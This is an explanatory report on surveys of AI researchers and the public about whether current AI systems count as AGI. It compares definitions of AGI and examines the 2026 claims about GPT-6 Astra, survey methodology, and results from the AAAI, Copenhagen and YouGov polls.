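# Surveys of Experts and the Public on Whether Current AI Systems Are AGI

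## What is being asked when a poll asks whether AI is already AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks about as well as people can. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one job, such as playing chess or filtering spam. For years most computer scientists thought AGI was a remote goal. In 2026 executives of some of the world's richest companies announced that they had reached it. Pollsters and academics have asked AI researchers and ordinary people whether existing systems are intelligent, whether they match human thinking, whether they have feelings, and occasionally whether they already count as AGI. Two people who give opposite answers to that last question may disagree about what the systems can do, or they may agree on the facts but mean different things by "AGI".

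The term has been vague from the start. Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used it in 1997 for systems that rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed". A few years later Shane Legg, who went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind, suggested the same term to Ben Goertzel for a book, unaware of Gubrud's paper. In the book, AGI required "a reasonable degree" of self-understanding and the ability to solve complex problems in a variety of contexts. Kahn (2026) recounts this history in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* and notes that this leaves open what degree is reasonable and which problems count.

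### Definitions that disagree about the same system

The lowest human standard in common use is what a typical person can do. Legg has described AGI as an agent that can do "the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do". According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he calls this "minimal AGI" and reserves "full AGI" for the entire range of human cognition, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies.

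A Google DeepMind group that includes Legg has proposed a way to measure something close to this. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition. The group would give an AI system and a large sample of people the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions, then calculate the share of people the system outscores on each faculty. The sample would represent all adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half of those adults on each one. A system below the median on even one faculty has a significant weakness, however well it does on the other nine. Researchers call this kind of mix, with some abilities far above typical human performance and others far below it, a jagged profile.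 Burnell and colleagues drew profiles only for hypothetical systems, because they judged that existing tests did not adequately cover attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking).

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) measures AI systems against the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, using tests adapted from those psychologists give people. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety led the group that wrote it, which included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. Long-term memory storage was among the worst deficits.

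Other definitions compare AI with specialists or with the whole workforce. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Performance at work seems easier to measure than cognition, but this definition leaves out abilities that nobody pays for. A system could also be able to do most jobs but not do them because of legal limits or public opposition. OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly used an even more commercial measure, tying AGI to the ability to generate $100 billion in profits.

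At the permissive end, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in 2023 that AGI was already here. They meant the large language models (LLMs) of the day, which were trained on huge amounts of text to predict and produce text but could do many things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas separates generality from level of ability. He considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, and the first LLMs general but barely articulate. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*.

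GPT-5 was AGI by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard, a little over halfway to AGI by the Hendrycks group's, and nowhere near it by OpenAI's charter. These verdicts differ because the standards differ, not because of any disagreement about what GPT-5 could do.

### The Levels of AGI scheme

An alternative to a yes-or-no question is to grade systems by level. In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, also from Google DeepMind, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) grade systems on performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is how wide a range of tasks it does at that standard. A general system qualifies for a level by reaching it on most non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills, and it may exceed that level on some.

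| Level of general AI | Performance on most tasks | Definitions of AGI that fit here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Legg and several others |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | OpenAI's charter |
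| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | (Artificial superintelligence, a separate idea) |

The right-hand column follows the paper's classification, which explains much of the public disagreement. The term "AGI" covers every level from the first to the fourth, so two people may both put a chatbot in the first row and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

The answer also depends on which people the AI is compared with. Morris and colleagues use "skilled adults", so they measure English writing, for instance, only against people who are literate and fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues use educated adults in general. A model that drafts contracts better than most adults but worse than the median lawyer could pass the second comparison and fail the first.

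Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of September 2023 as "emerging" AGI. They judged the chatbots "competent" at short essays and simple coding, but below that level at most other tasks, including mathematics. A September 2025 revision keeps this rating and still lists "competent AGI" as not yet achieved, but it uses the same example systems, so it is little help in judging the models of late 2026, some of which solve research-level mathematics. Readers can't easily rate the newer models themselves, because Morris and colleagues deliberately leave open which tasks count and what share of them a system must pass. They expect that share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too.

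### How the question became live in 2026

In March, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, appeared on Lex Fridman's podcast. Fridman proposed an unusual test of AGI, whether an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and asked if that might happen within five to 20 years. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, in a remark that made the headlines. He added that Fridman had not said the company must stay that valuable. Kahn reports that later in the conversation Huang put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

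OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At the press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He spoke more loosely in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement. There he called AGI "almost blurry", said people have their own definitions of it, and said that the previous model, Astra, or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". Read literally, that last statement is a prediction about public opinion, which a poll could test.

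Three days after the launch, Huang congratulated OpenAI on X and wrote, without his earlier hedging, "AGI has arrived." He has a financial interest in the claim. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and supplied the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). OpenAI's official account listed benchmark results but did not use the term AGI.

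Most of the replies were about the missing definition. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims for LLMs, complained of "no evidence and no definitions". The research consultancy Forrester agreed that Huang's post sounded like marketing, but titled its own piece *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* and accused independent critics of changing the standard for AGI to something closer to superintelligence. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because the G stands for "general".

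### What the AGI Society compared

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, compared Astra's results with tests for AGI proposed over the decades. The Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that neither Huang nor Brockman specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. The Next Web did credit Brockman with OpenAI's charter definition, but it gave that definition as "systems generally smarter than humans", whereas the charter's wording is about economically valuable work.

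Astra came closest to a clean pass on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that require a system to explore an unfamiliar environment and work out the goal without instructions. It needed fewer actions than the median person in the comparison group on 96% of the levels. Its score depends heavily on the harness, the software that surrounds the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between steps. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI and warns against treating a perfect score as proof of AGI.

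The Society's table cites evidence from earlier GPT models for two of the oldest proposals, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test. In the imitation game, a machine tries to pass for a human in a text conversation. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain from its design. Nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the other proposed dimensions. The comparison also includes ten tasks devised by Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would count eight successes as strong evidence of generality.

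These results are enough to settle only the least demanding of the definitions above, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's, by which Astra is plainly general. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, which is expert performance or better in one field. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software, and 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. These scores are very strong but somewhat uneven. They do not establish that Astra beats the median adult on all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties, because none of them measures social cognition, and they cannot show that it outperforms people at most paid work.

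The Society also points out that, within days of the declarations, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof was still under independent scrutiny when the Society wrote. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had produced it and that Astra had then formalised and verified it. The proof is therefore stronger evidence of what OpenAI's systems could do in September 2026 than of what Astra could do. A poll about "current AI" is ambiguous in the same way, because respondents could take the phrase to mean the product on their phone, the best model on sale, or everything the laboratories can do between them.

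### Todd's worked case

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, asked the same question a little earlier in *Do we already have AGI?*, when people on X were calling GPT-5.3 and the coding agent Claude Code AGI. Todd concludes that the answer is no under each of four definitions: the "competent" level of Morris and colleagues, the Hendrycks group's standard of a well-educated adult, the definition in OpenAI's charter, and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's definition of AGI as at least as good as people at nearly everything cognitive.

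He grants that the systems were already superhuman at recalling information and expert at coding tasks of several hours. But he thought almost any person could still beat them at projects lasting more than a couple of days, at visual navigation, at dealing with someone who is trying to cheat them, and at learning from experience over more than about a week. He thinks the distinction matters because an AI with narrower abilities than a person remains a tool, while one that can do nearly everything a person can do would act more like an addition to the labour force. He worries that calling today's systems AGI makes actual AGI sound less significant than it would be.

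Todd considers the objection that current AI already has the raw intelligence and lacks only the scaffolding. He answers that some of the gaps are in basic skills, and that there is no AGI until somebody builds the scaffolding anyway. ARC Prize's figures support the objection, at least on one benchmark, where a change of harness closed almost the whole gap. Burnell and colleagues would count the harness as part of the system, though they admit this is odd, like saying that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

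Todd reached his verdict in early 2026, and some of his evidence is out of date. He wrote that models often failed at simple web navigation, but Astra can book a tennis court while doing other work. Even some people who set the bar at a typical person agreed with his answer. Legg, for example, treated minimal AGI as still to come when he gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, according to The Decoder.

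Todd also mentions that about 70% of people at the biggest AI conference seemed to know what the letters AGI stand for, compared with about 10% of the public. A pollster who uses the acronym without explaining it is therefore collecting a lot of guesses. Spelling it out helps only partly because, as Agüera y Arcas told Musser, many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or are wondering whether the machine is conscious or has a soul. Pollsters can instead give respondents a definition to read before they answer, but the choice of definition can itself change the percentages.

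### Four questions that sound alike

Press reports often run together four kinds of survey question, and an answer to one settles very little about the others.

A **verdict question** is about present systems: is today's AI intelligent, or is it AGI? Brockman's "we're there" answers a question of this kind.

A **forecast question** is about when a milestone will come, or how probable it is by some date. Legg's forecast of 50% by 2028 implies that he would have answered no to the verdict question at the time, but many forecasts don't imply this, because the respondent may have a harder milestone in mind than the one in the headline.

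A **method question** is about whether a given technique will lead to AGI. Brockman answered one in the spring of 2026 when he said of text models that "it is going to go to AGI", in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. He was not saying that the models of that month were already AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) put a method question to researchers in a survey it published in 2025. A researcher who doubts that scaling up current techniques will produce AGI may still expect AGI soon by another route.

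In a **comparison question**, respondents judge whether AI is smarter than a human or thinks as well as one. They can say yes and still answer no to the verdict question, since even a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic. The answer also depends on which human the respondent pictures. Goertzel, who has been using Astra, told Musser that it does nothing he could not do himself, only faster. Most people can't do everything he can, so a respondent who pictures an average person may be more likely to say yes.

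Huang's March interview shows how easily these kinds of question are confused. Fridman asked for a forecast about a company worth $1 billion. Huang answered with a verdict on current AI, and the news coverage reported the verdict without mentioning the company.

### Some polling terms

A poll questions a **sample**, a small part of the population that the pollster wants to describe. Another sample drawn the same way would give slightly different answers, and the **margin of error** expresses how different. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a proportion *p* give some answer, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If respondents are split evenly, the margin is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 respondents and about 10 with 100. The margin is larger for comparisons between groups. If a pollster gives two wordings to 500 people each, the difference between the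 groups has a margin of about 6 points. The formula accounts only for chance in who is sampled, not for respondents who misread the question or understand "AGI" differently from one another.

**Weighting** corrects a sample that doesn't match the population. Suppose graduates are 60% of a sample but 40% of the country, and 30% of graduates and 50% of everyone else say that AI already matches human thinking. The raw result is 38%. Counting each graduate less and each non-graduate more, to match their shares of the country, raises it to 42%. Weighting can correct only the imbalances that the pollster measures. If keen chatbot users were more likely to take the survey within every age group and education level, the weighted figure would still overrepresent their views.

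That risk is the main reason to ask where a sample came from. In a **probability sample**, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, for example because the pollster draws home addresses at random. An **opt-in panel** is a pool of people who signed up to take surveys, often online and for a small reward. Pollsters choose respondents from the pool and weight them to resemble the population. Nobody knows the chance that a given person would have joined, so the poll's margin of error depends on the assumption that the weighting worked. Organisers of surveys of AI researchers typically write to everyone on a list, such as everyone who published at a conference, and most of the uncertainty comes from who replies.

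Many of the questions use an **agree–disagree scale**. Respondents read a statement, such as "current AI systems are intelligent", and choose a point between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree", often with a neutral midpoint. Reports usually combine the answers on each side, so "45% agree" may consist of 10% who strongly agree and 35% who somewhat agree. Some respondents also tend to agree with any statement, so changing the wording to "current AI systems are not intelligent" will not necessarily reverse the results.

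## What do researchers say about present systems?

Surveys of AI researchers mostly collect forecasts, such as the year machines will outperform people at every task. They collect opinions about existing systems less often. In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) came closest to asking researchers whether current systems are AGI. Of the 303 people who completed their survey, 29% agreed that current LLM-based systems are intelligent.

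### Are LLM-based systems intelligent?

Højer and colleagues, who work at two universities in Copenhagen, ran the survey from November 2024 to January 2025. They advertised it on Bluesky, LinkedIn and seven academic mailing lists, and within research groups they knew. The largest groups of respondents worked in natural language processing (NLP, the branch of computer science that deals with human language), machine learning, neuroscience and computational linguistics. Academics and students outnumbered people in industry by 240 to 59, and most respondents worked in north-western Europe or North America.

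The survey invitation was open, so nobody knows how many people saw it, and no response rate can be calculated. A random sample of 300 would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, but this sample was not random, and people who care about the word "intelligence" were probably more likely to take part. Another 86 people started the survey without finishing it. Many of them left after the background questions, just as the questions about intelligence began. Højer and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers find it hard to say what they mean by "intelligence", although people also abandon online surveys for other reasons.

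Respondents had four answers to choose from, with no neutral midpoint.

| Statement | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current LLM-based systems are intelligent | 3% | 27% | 40% | 31% |
| Future systems based on similar technology will be intelligent | 7% | 33% | 44% | 16% |

Because of rounding, the first row adds up to 101% and the combined agreement is 29%, not 30%. About ten times as many respondents strongly disagreed as strongly agreed, so the sceptics were also much surer of their view. Answers varied with career stage, field and research goals.

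The question behind the second row began "If current LLM-based systems do not satisfy your criteria for intelligence", so people who already considered the systems intelligent had no proper way to answer, though most respondents answered anyway. Agreement was about 10 points higher for future systems than for current ones. The bigger change was in strong disagreement, which fell by half. Højer and colleagues suggest that some of this shift may reflect reluctance to commit to a prediction rather than optimism.

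The respondents were judging the LLMs of late 2024. The questionnaire mentioned ChatGPT as an example, and the paper also discusses GPT-4 and o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. GPT-5 came out more than six months after the survey closed, and GPT-6 Astra more than a year and a half after.

These researchers' answers about intelligence don't show how many of them thought AGI had arrived. That share could be higher than the 29% who called LLMs intelligent, because 35% of respondents counted consciousness as relevant to intelligence. Someone with that view could deny that a machine is intelligent even if it outperformed every human at every task, while Morris and colleagues would put the same machine at the top of their scale. The share could also be lower, because a respondent could call an LLM intelligent in the way that a cat is intelligent, without thinking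 that it can do most of what people can.

Some respondents resented having to choose. One wrote that intelligence has several dimensions, each a matter of degree, and that "there is no threshold" between intelligent and unintelligent. Another traced the idea of intelligence to eugenics and racism, and had ticked some criteria for it only "under duress". Højer and colleagues knew the objection and chose the format anyway, partly because asking about degrees of intelligence implies that all minds can be ranked on a single scale, which some researchers also reject. Two-thirds of the answers are in the two milder columns, and because of this format nobody can tell how many of those people would have picked "it depends" had it been offered.

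### What the respondents were looking for

Højer and colleagues asked respondents what intelligence meant to them before asking about LLMs. They started from 72 definitions that Shane Legg and others had collected in 2007, added some later literature, and arrived at 13 criteria. They briefly defined ten of these and left respondents to interpret the other three. Respondents ticked the criteria relevant to how they used the word "intelligence", and later ticked those they thought current LLM-based systems lacked.

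| Criterion | Meaning supplied | Important | Lacking in LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Handling new types of data and situations | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | Making sense of new environments or tasks | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | Logical inference | 83% | 59% |
| Knowledge acquisition | Gaining knowledge and skills | 79% | 44% |
| Problem solving | Solving problems in a familiar domain | 74% | 32% |
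| Planning | Anticipating events and organising actions by a strategy | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | Extracting useful information from the environment and acting on it | 63% | 47% |
| Language understanding | None | 57% | 36% |
| Creativity | None | 56% | 50% |
| Goal achievement | Accomplishing defined objectives | 55% | 32% |
| Interaction with an environment | Physical or virtual | 45% | 43% |
| Consciousness | None | 35% | 63% |
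| Embodiment | Being situated in a physical environment | 23% | 53% |

More than four in five respondents chose each of the top three criteria, and the choices hardly differed between fields or occupations. This suggests that most of these researchers were looking for similar things in late 2024 and disagreed about whether LLMs had them, not only about what "intelligence" means. They may agree less than the results suggest, because, as Højer and colleagues admit, terms such as "reasoning" also lack clear definitions, and two people can choose the same criterion but mean different things.

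The last column shows that respondents considered LLMs more capable in some areas than others. Only 32% thought LLMs could not solve problems in a familiar domain, while 54% thought they could not handle new kinds of situations.

However, leaving a criterion unticked is weak evidence that a respondent thought LLMs met it. ChatGPT has no body, yet 47% of respondents did not tick embodiment as lacking, perhaps because they thought it irrelevant. Likewise, the 68% who did not tick problem-solving did not necessarily believe LLMs could do it. About 46% did not tick generalisation as lacking, but only 29% called the systems intelligent, so at least 17% did not call them intelligent despite leaving generalisation unticked. Some of these people may have thought the systems failed another criterion. Others may have hesitated to say what LLMs cannot do, which is how Højer and colleagues interpret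 the generally lower figures in the last column.

The 59% for reasoning is probably the most outdated figure, given how well Astra does at research-level mathematics. The figure for generalisation may have changed too. When Højer and colleagues asked which existing tests measure intelligence, 62% of respondents said that no such test existed, but the most popular of the listed options, at 37%, was tests of generalisation. The paper's example of such a test is the original ARC challenge, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, on which Astra did so well. Nobody has since asked these respondents whether such results changed their minds.

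### Between ants and amoebas

Højer and colleagues also gave respondents a list of living things and machines and asked which they considered intelligent. Nearly everyone chose average human adults. Cats and ants were both chosen more often than any artificial system. LLM-based chatbots were chosen more often than amoebas, self-driving cars, chess programs and older chatbots.

The ranking is based on how many respondents called each one intelligent, and more were willing to say this of ants than of ChatGPT. This doesn't mean that researchers think ChatGPT is less intelligent than an ant. A respondent who ticked both gave no opinion about which was more intelligent, and one who ticked neither may have been using a strict definition that only humans and cats meet.

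The ranking suggests that many researchers use "intelligent" to mean something other than skill at cognitive tasks, since LLMs could summarise a contract in 2024 and no ant can. Perhaps respondents gave ants credit for coping with a changing environment on their own, although fewer than half had listed interaction with an environment among their criteria. LLM-based agents, which can take actions such as browsing websites, received slightly fewer ticks than ordinary chatbots, so respondents were not rewarding autonomy alone. Most definitions of AGI are about performance on tasks, so the ant comparison is almost useless for those definitions.

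### What NLP researchers thought before ChatGPT

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) is useful mainly as history, because it surveyed specialists in natural language processing in May and June 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT came out. The large models it mentions are OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. The results cover only people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main publication venues in the previous three years. There were 327 such respondents, about 5% of the 6,323 researchers who qualified.

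Respondents split almost evenly, with 51% agreeing, on whether some model "trained only on text", given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Agreement rose to 67% on a second item, about a model that also had access to images or other kinds of data. Neither item measured opinions about existing systems, since a respondent could think that GPT-3 understood nothing and still agree that some future model might.

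On another item, 57% agreed that recent large-scale models were "significant steps toward the development of AGI". This wording, too, is about future AGI, because a step toward AGI is normally something short of it. People who thought text-only models could understand language were more likely to see recent work as a step toward AGI (rank correlation 0.42). Michael and colleagues suggest that this reflects a loose division between optimists and pessimists about language models, though they warn against sorting individuals into two camps.

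Michael and colleagues deliberately left "AGI" and "understand" undefined and told respondents to answer according to how they thought the community should use each term. Many complained that this made the questions about understanding harder, but only 3–5% marked any of those questions as ill-posed. The 51% therefore combines respondents' opinions about models with their opinions about what a word should mean.

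The sample also overrepresented the United States, which supplied 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional body. Among respondents, 61% of Americans agreed that a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31% of Europeans, so the overall figure of 51% may be too high for the field as a whole.

In a second round of questions, respondents guessed how many of their colleagues would agree with each statement. They picked one of five bands, such as 40–60%, and Michael and colleagues averaged the midpoints. The average guess for the statement on text-only understanding was 49%, almost exactly right. Respondents expected 47% of their colleagues to agree that scaled-up versions of existing techniques, with resources that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important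 problem in NLP. The actual figure was 17%, and this gap was the largest in the survey. Respondents who said they were completely confident in their guesses had the largest average error, nearly 21 points.

That result is a good reason to be wary of anyone's impression of what "the field" thinks, even an insider's. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, reported that many researchers saw companies' claims that human-level AI is imminent as marketing spin. That may well be true, but "many" could mean 20% or 80%. Researchers in the Copenhagen survey seem to have been more cautious about guessing their peers' views. About 45% thought that more of their peers would agree than disagree with their notion of intelligence, and 35% were unsure.

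Højer and colleagues compare their results with the 2022 survey and see a change. In 2022, respondents split evenly on whether text-only models could be said to understand language. In the winter of 2024–25, only 36% listed understanding among the things that LLMs lacked. These two figures can't establish that opinion shifted, though it may have, and the arrival of ChatGPT would be an obvious cause. The later question was about what existing systems lack, while the 2022 question was about what some model could do in principle. The later survey also reached neuroscientists, philosophers and others who would not have qualified for the first. And, as the answers about embodiment suggest, not ticking "lacking" is a much weaker statement than agreeing that a machine understands.

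### The 76% that doubt scaling

In a survey by the AAAI, an association of AI researchers, 76% of respondents considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. This response to a question about methods is the figure journalists quote most often. AAAI (2025) published the results in a report on the future of AI research, written by a panel of 24 experienced researchers under the association's president, Francesca Rossi. Of the 475 respondents, about two-thirds gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and about 20% were students. Just over half were in North America.

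The 76% may not be a share of all 475 respondents, because they chose which themes to answer questions about. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI, meaning AI with a physical body. If between 31% and 55% answered the questions on AGI, the 76% is a share of roughly 150 to 260 people, probably those most interested in AGI.

The panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). Respondents could have known GPT-4 and o1, and late respondents may have known DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025 that the panel cites. None of them could have known GPT-5 or later models.

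Headlines soon presented this result as a judgment on existing models, as in Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* is closer to the survey question, but it narrows "current AI approaches" to language models. IBM's *Beyond big models* mentions the survey alongside the observation that existing models fall short of human intelligence in key ways, which was reasonable to write in 2025 but was not what the 76% had said.

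Three imaginary respondents show why the inference fails. Anna thinks LLMs are elaborate autocomplete and AGI is a century away. Ben thinks the systems of early 2025 are nearly AGI and that a new technique for long-term memory will complete them within two years. Chloe agrees with Ben about the systems but thinks more data and computing power will be enough. Anna and Ben both answer "unlikely" despite disagreeing about almost everything to do with present AI, while Chloe, who shares Ben's opinion of present AI, gives the opposite answer. The question separates people by their opinion of a method, which can go with almost any opinion about how good the systems already are.

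The 76% who thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI presumably also thought that those approaches had not produced it already. If asked in early 2025 whether AGI existed, they would probably have said no, by their own definitions of the term. The remaining 24% could have included people who expected AGI from further scaling, people who were undecided and people who thought it had already arrived, so the share who would have said that AGI existed could have been anywhere from zero to 24%. This is a much weaker finding than "scientists agree", and it doesn't show how far from AGI the respondents thought the systems were.

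The arrival of AGI would not necessarily prove the 76% wrong either, because it is unclear what counts as scaling up a current approach. One researcher might see training a model to reason at length, as OpenAI did with o1, as more of the same, while another might see it as a new idea. If everyone agreed tomorrow that Astra was AGI, a respondent from 2025 could fairly reply that building it took more than scale.

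Other answers in the same survey have the same limitation, because they concern what AGI or human-level reasoning would require, not whether current systems are AGI. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84% of respondents thought neural networks alone were insufficient for AGI. In the questions on reasoning, 61.8% estimated that symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of any system with human-level reasoning.

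The reasoning questions help clarify what researchers mean by "reasoning", which the Copenhagen survey left unclear. AAAI asked what a process must have to count as reasoning. Most respondents chose the ability to incorporate knowledge (77.5%), the ability to provide explanations (72.5%), and having multiple steps (56.9%). Only 37.4% required guaranteed correctness. This is a fairly relaxed standard, and o1 arguably already met much of it. The 59% who told Højer and colleagues that LLMs lacked reasoning presumably either applied a stricter standard or did not believe that the steps a model writes out are the real basis of its answer.

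The AAAI survey came closest to asking for a verdict on current systems in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality* (2025), work on which was chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Of those who answered, 79% disagreed with the statement that "the current perception of AI capabilities matches the reality" of AI research and development. The chapter interprets this as a judgement that people overrate AI. Most respondents very likely meant that, since 74% also agreed that hype was driving the direction of research. But the statement would also be false if the public underrated AI, and it doesn't specify whose perception is at issue. Only 36% of the survey's respondents answered this set of questions, and the chapter warns that they had selected themselves. Even at face value, the result is about the gap between AI's reputation and reality, so a researcher who thought that AI was impressive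 but that the press described it as magical would also have disagreed.

The panel members gave one direct verdict of their own. In the chapter on embodied AI, they wrote that nobody could yet build an agent that acts in the physical world with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks, though some or even most of the building blocks might exist. This was the opinion of a few specialists, not a survey result, and it concerns physical tasks, which many definitions of AGI leave out.

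### Since Astra

As of early December 2026, no known poll had asked AI researchers whether Astra, or any other named model, is AGI. Brockman's and Huang's claims in September drew plenty of expert comment. Information Age, for instance, gathered reactions from Australian specialists under a headline saying that experts disagree. Such coverage is useful for learning the arguments but not for estimating how many researchers hold each view, because journalists choose which experts to include. The AGI Society's comparison was an evaluation of the model, not a poll of researchers.

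Two surveys from 2026 touch on the question indirectly. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. This is an opinion about policy, and a researcher could hold it because he or she believes that AGI has arrived, that it is close, or that systems well short of AGI are already dangerous.

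*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean analysis of AGI predictions, describes a forecast by the LEAP panel of experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median forecast was 2050. At least half of the forecasts were therefore for 2050 or later, which implies that those panellists did not think AGI already existed.

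That "no" depends heavily on the definition. The performance requirement is close to the "expert" level of Morris and colleagues, and the cost limit would exclude a system that could do everything required but was too expensive to run. A panellist could have dated this milestone to 2050 and still agreed that the AI of spring 2026 met Legg's standard of what people can typically do. The panel also answered about four months before OpenAI released Astra.

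## Does the public think human-level AI already exists?

Researchers have rarely been asked whether AGI exists, but pollsters have asked the public for years whether machines match or surpass human intelligence. In July 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the pollster YouGov asked Americans whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person. A third (33%) said better, 25% said about the same and 29% said worse, so 58% thought AI could think at least as well as the average person.

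YouGov surveyed 1,110 adult citizens from its opt-in panel between 16 and 20 July, and weighted the results by age, education, past voting and several other characteristics. The margin of error is about 4 points, so 58% is a clear majority if the weighting worked. The 4-point lead of "better" over "worse" could easily be chance, because the margin for the gap between two answers in the same poll is wider than the margin for either answer, and here it is about 6 points.

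### Better at thinking than whom?

YouGov made the same comparison with other groups and some well-known individuals. The table shows the percentage who said AI thinks better than the person or group, minus the percentage who said it thinks worse.

| AI compared with | "Better" minus "worse" (points) |
|---|---|
| Average toddler | +45 |
| Average elementary school student | +40 |
| Joe Biden | +34 |
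| Donald Trump | +33 |
| Average high school student | +27 |
| Republicans | +15 |
| Democrats | +13 |
| Barack Obama | +10 |
| Average person | +4 |
| Average computer programmer | +2 |
| Average college professor | +1 |
| Neil deGrasse Tyson, an astrophysicist | −4 |

Some of these answers reflect views of the humans in the comparison more than views of AI. AI led both Democrats and Republicans by at least 13 points but led the average person only narrowly, because supporters of each party have a low opinion of how the other side thinks. Tyson was the only individual whom more respondents placed above AI than below it. The list also included "you", and more respondents rated AI's thinking above their own than below it.

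The results for ordinary adults are harder to explain, because AI did almost as well against a professor as against the average person, but far better against a high school student. The same share of respondents, 29%, said that AI thinks worse than the average person and that it thinks worse than the average professor. If respondents had been ranking AI on a single scale of ability, more of them should have put it below the professor. Perhaps many of that 29% believe that machines don't really think, and would give the same answer whichever adult YouGov named. The toddler result fits this explanation. No toddler can write an essay, yet more than a quarter of Americans did not say that AI thinks better than a toddler. The lead on that question was 45 points, so the share who did say it can't have been higher than about 73%.

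### Facts, reasoning and professional work

Answers also depended on the kind of thinking. For questions that require factual knowledge, 44% said AI was better than people and 18% said it was worse. For complex reasoning, 33% said it was better and 28% said it was worse. But for creativity, only 25% said it was better and 37% said it was worse. People who use AI a lot rated it higher on all three.

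YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a poll that used a harder test, asking how capable AI was "now" at ten tasks compared with professionals. YouGov polled 1,122 adult citizens in August 2025, within days of GPT-5's release. The table combines "much" and "somewhat" better, does the same for worse, and leaves out people who were not sure.

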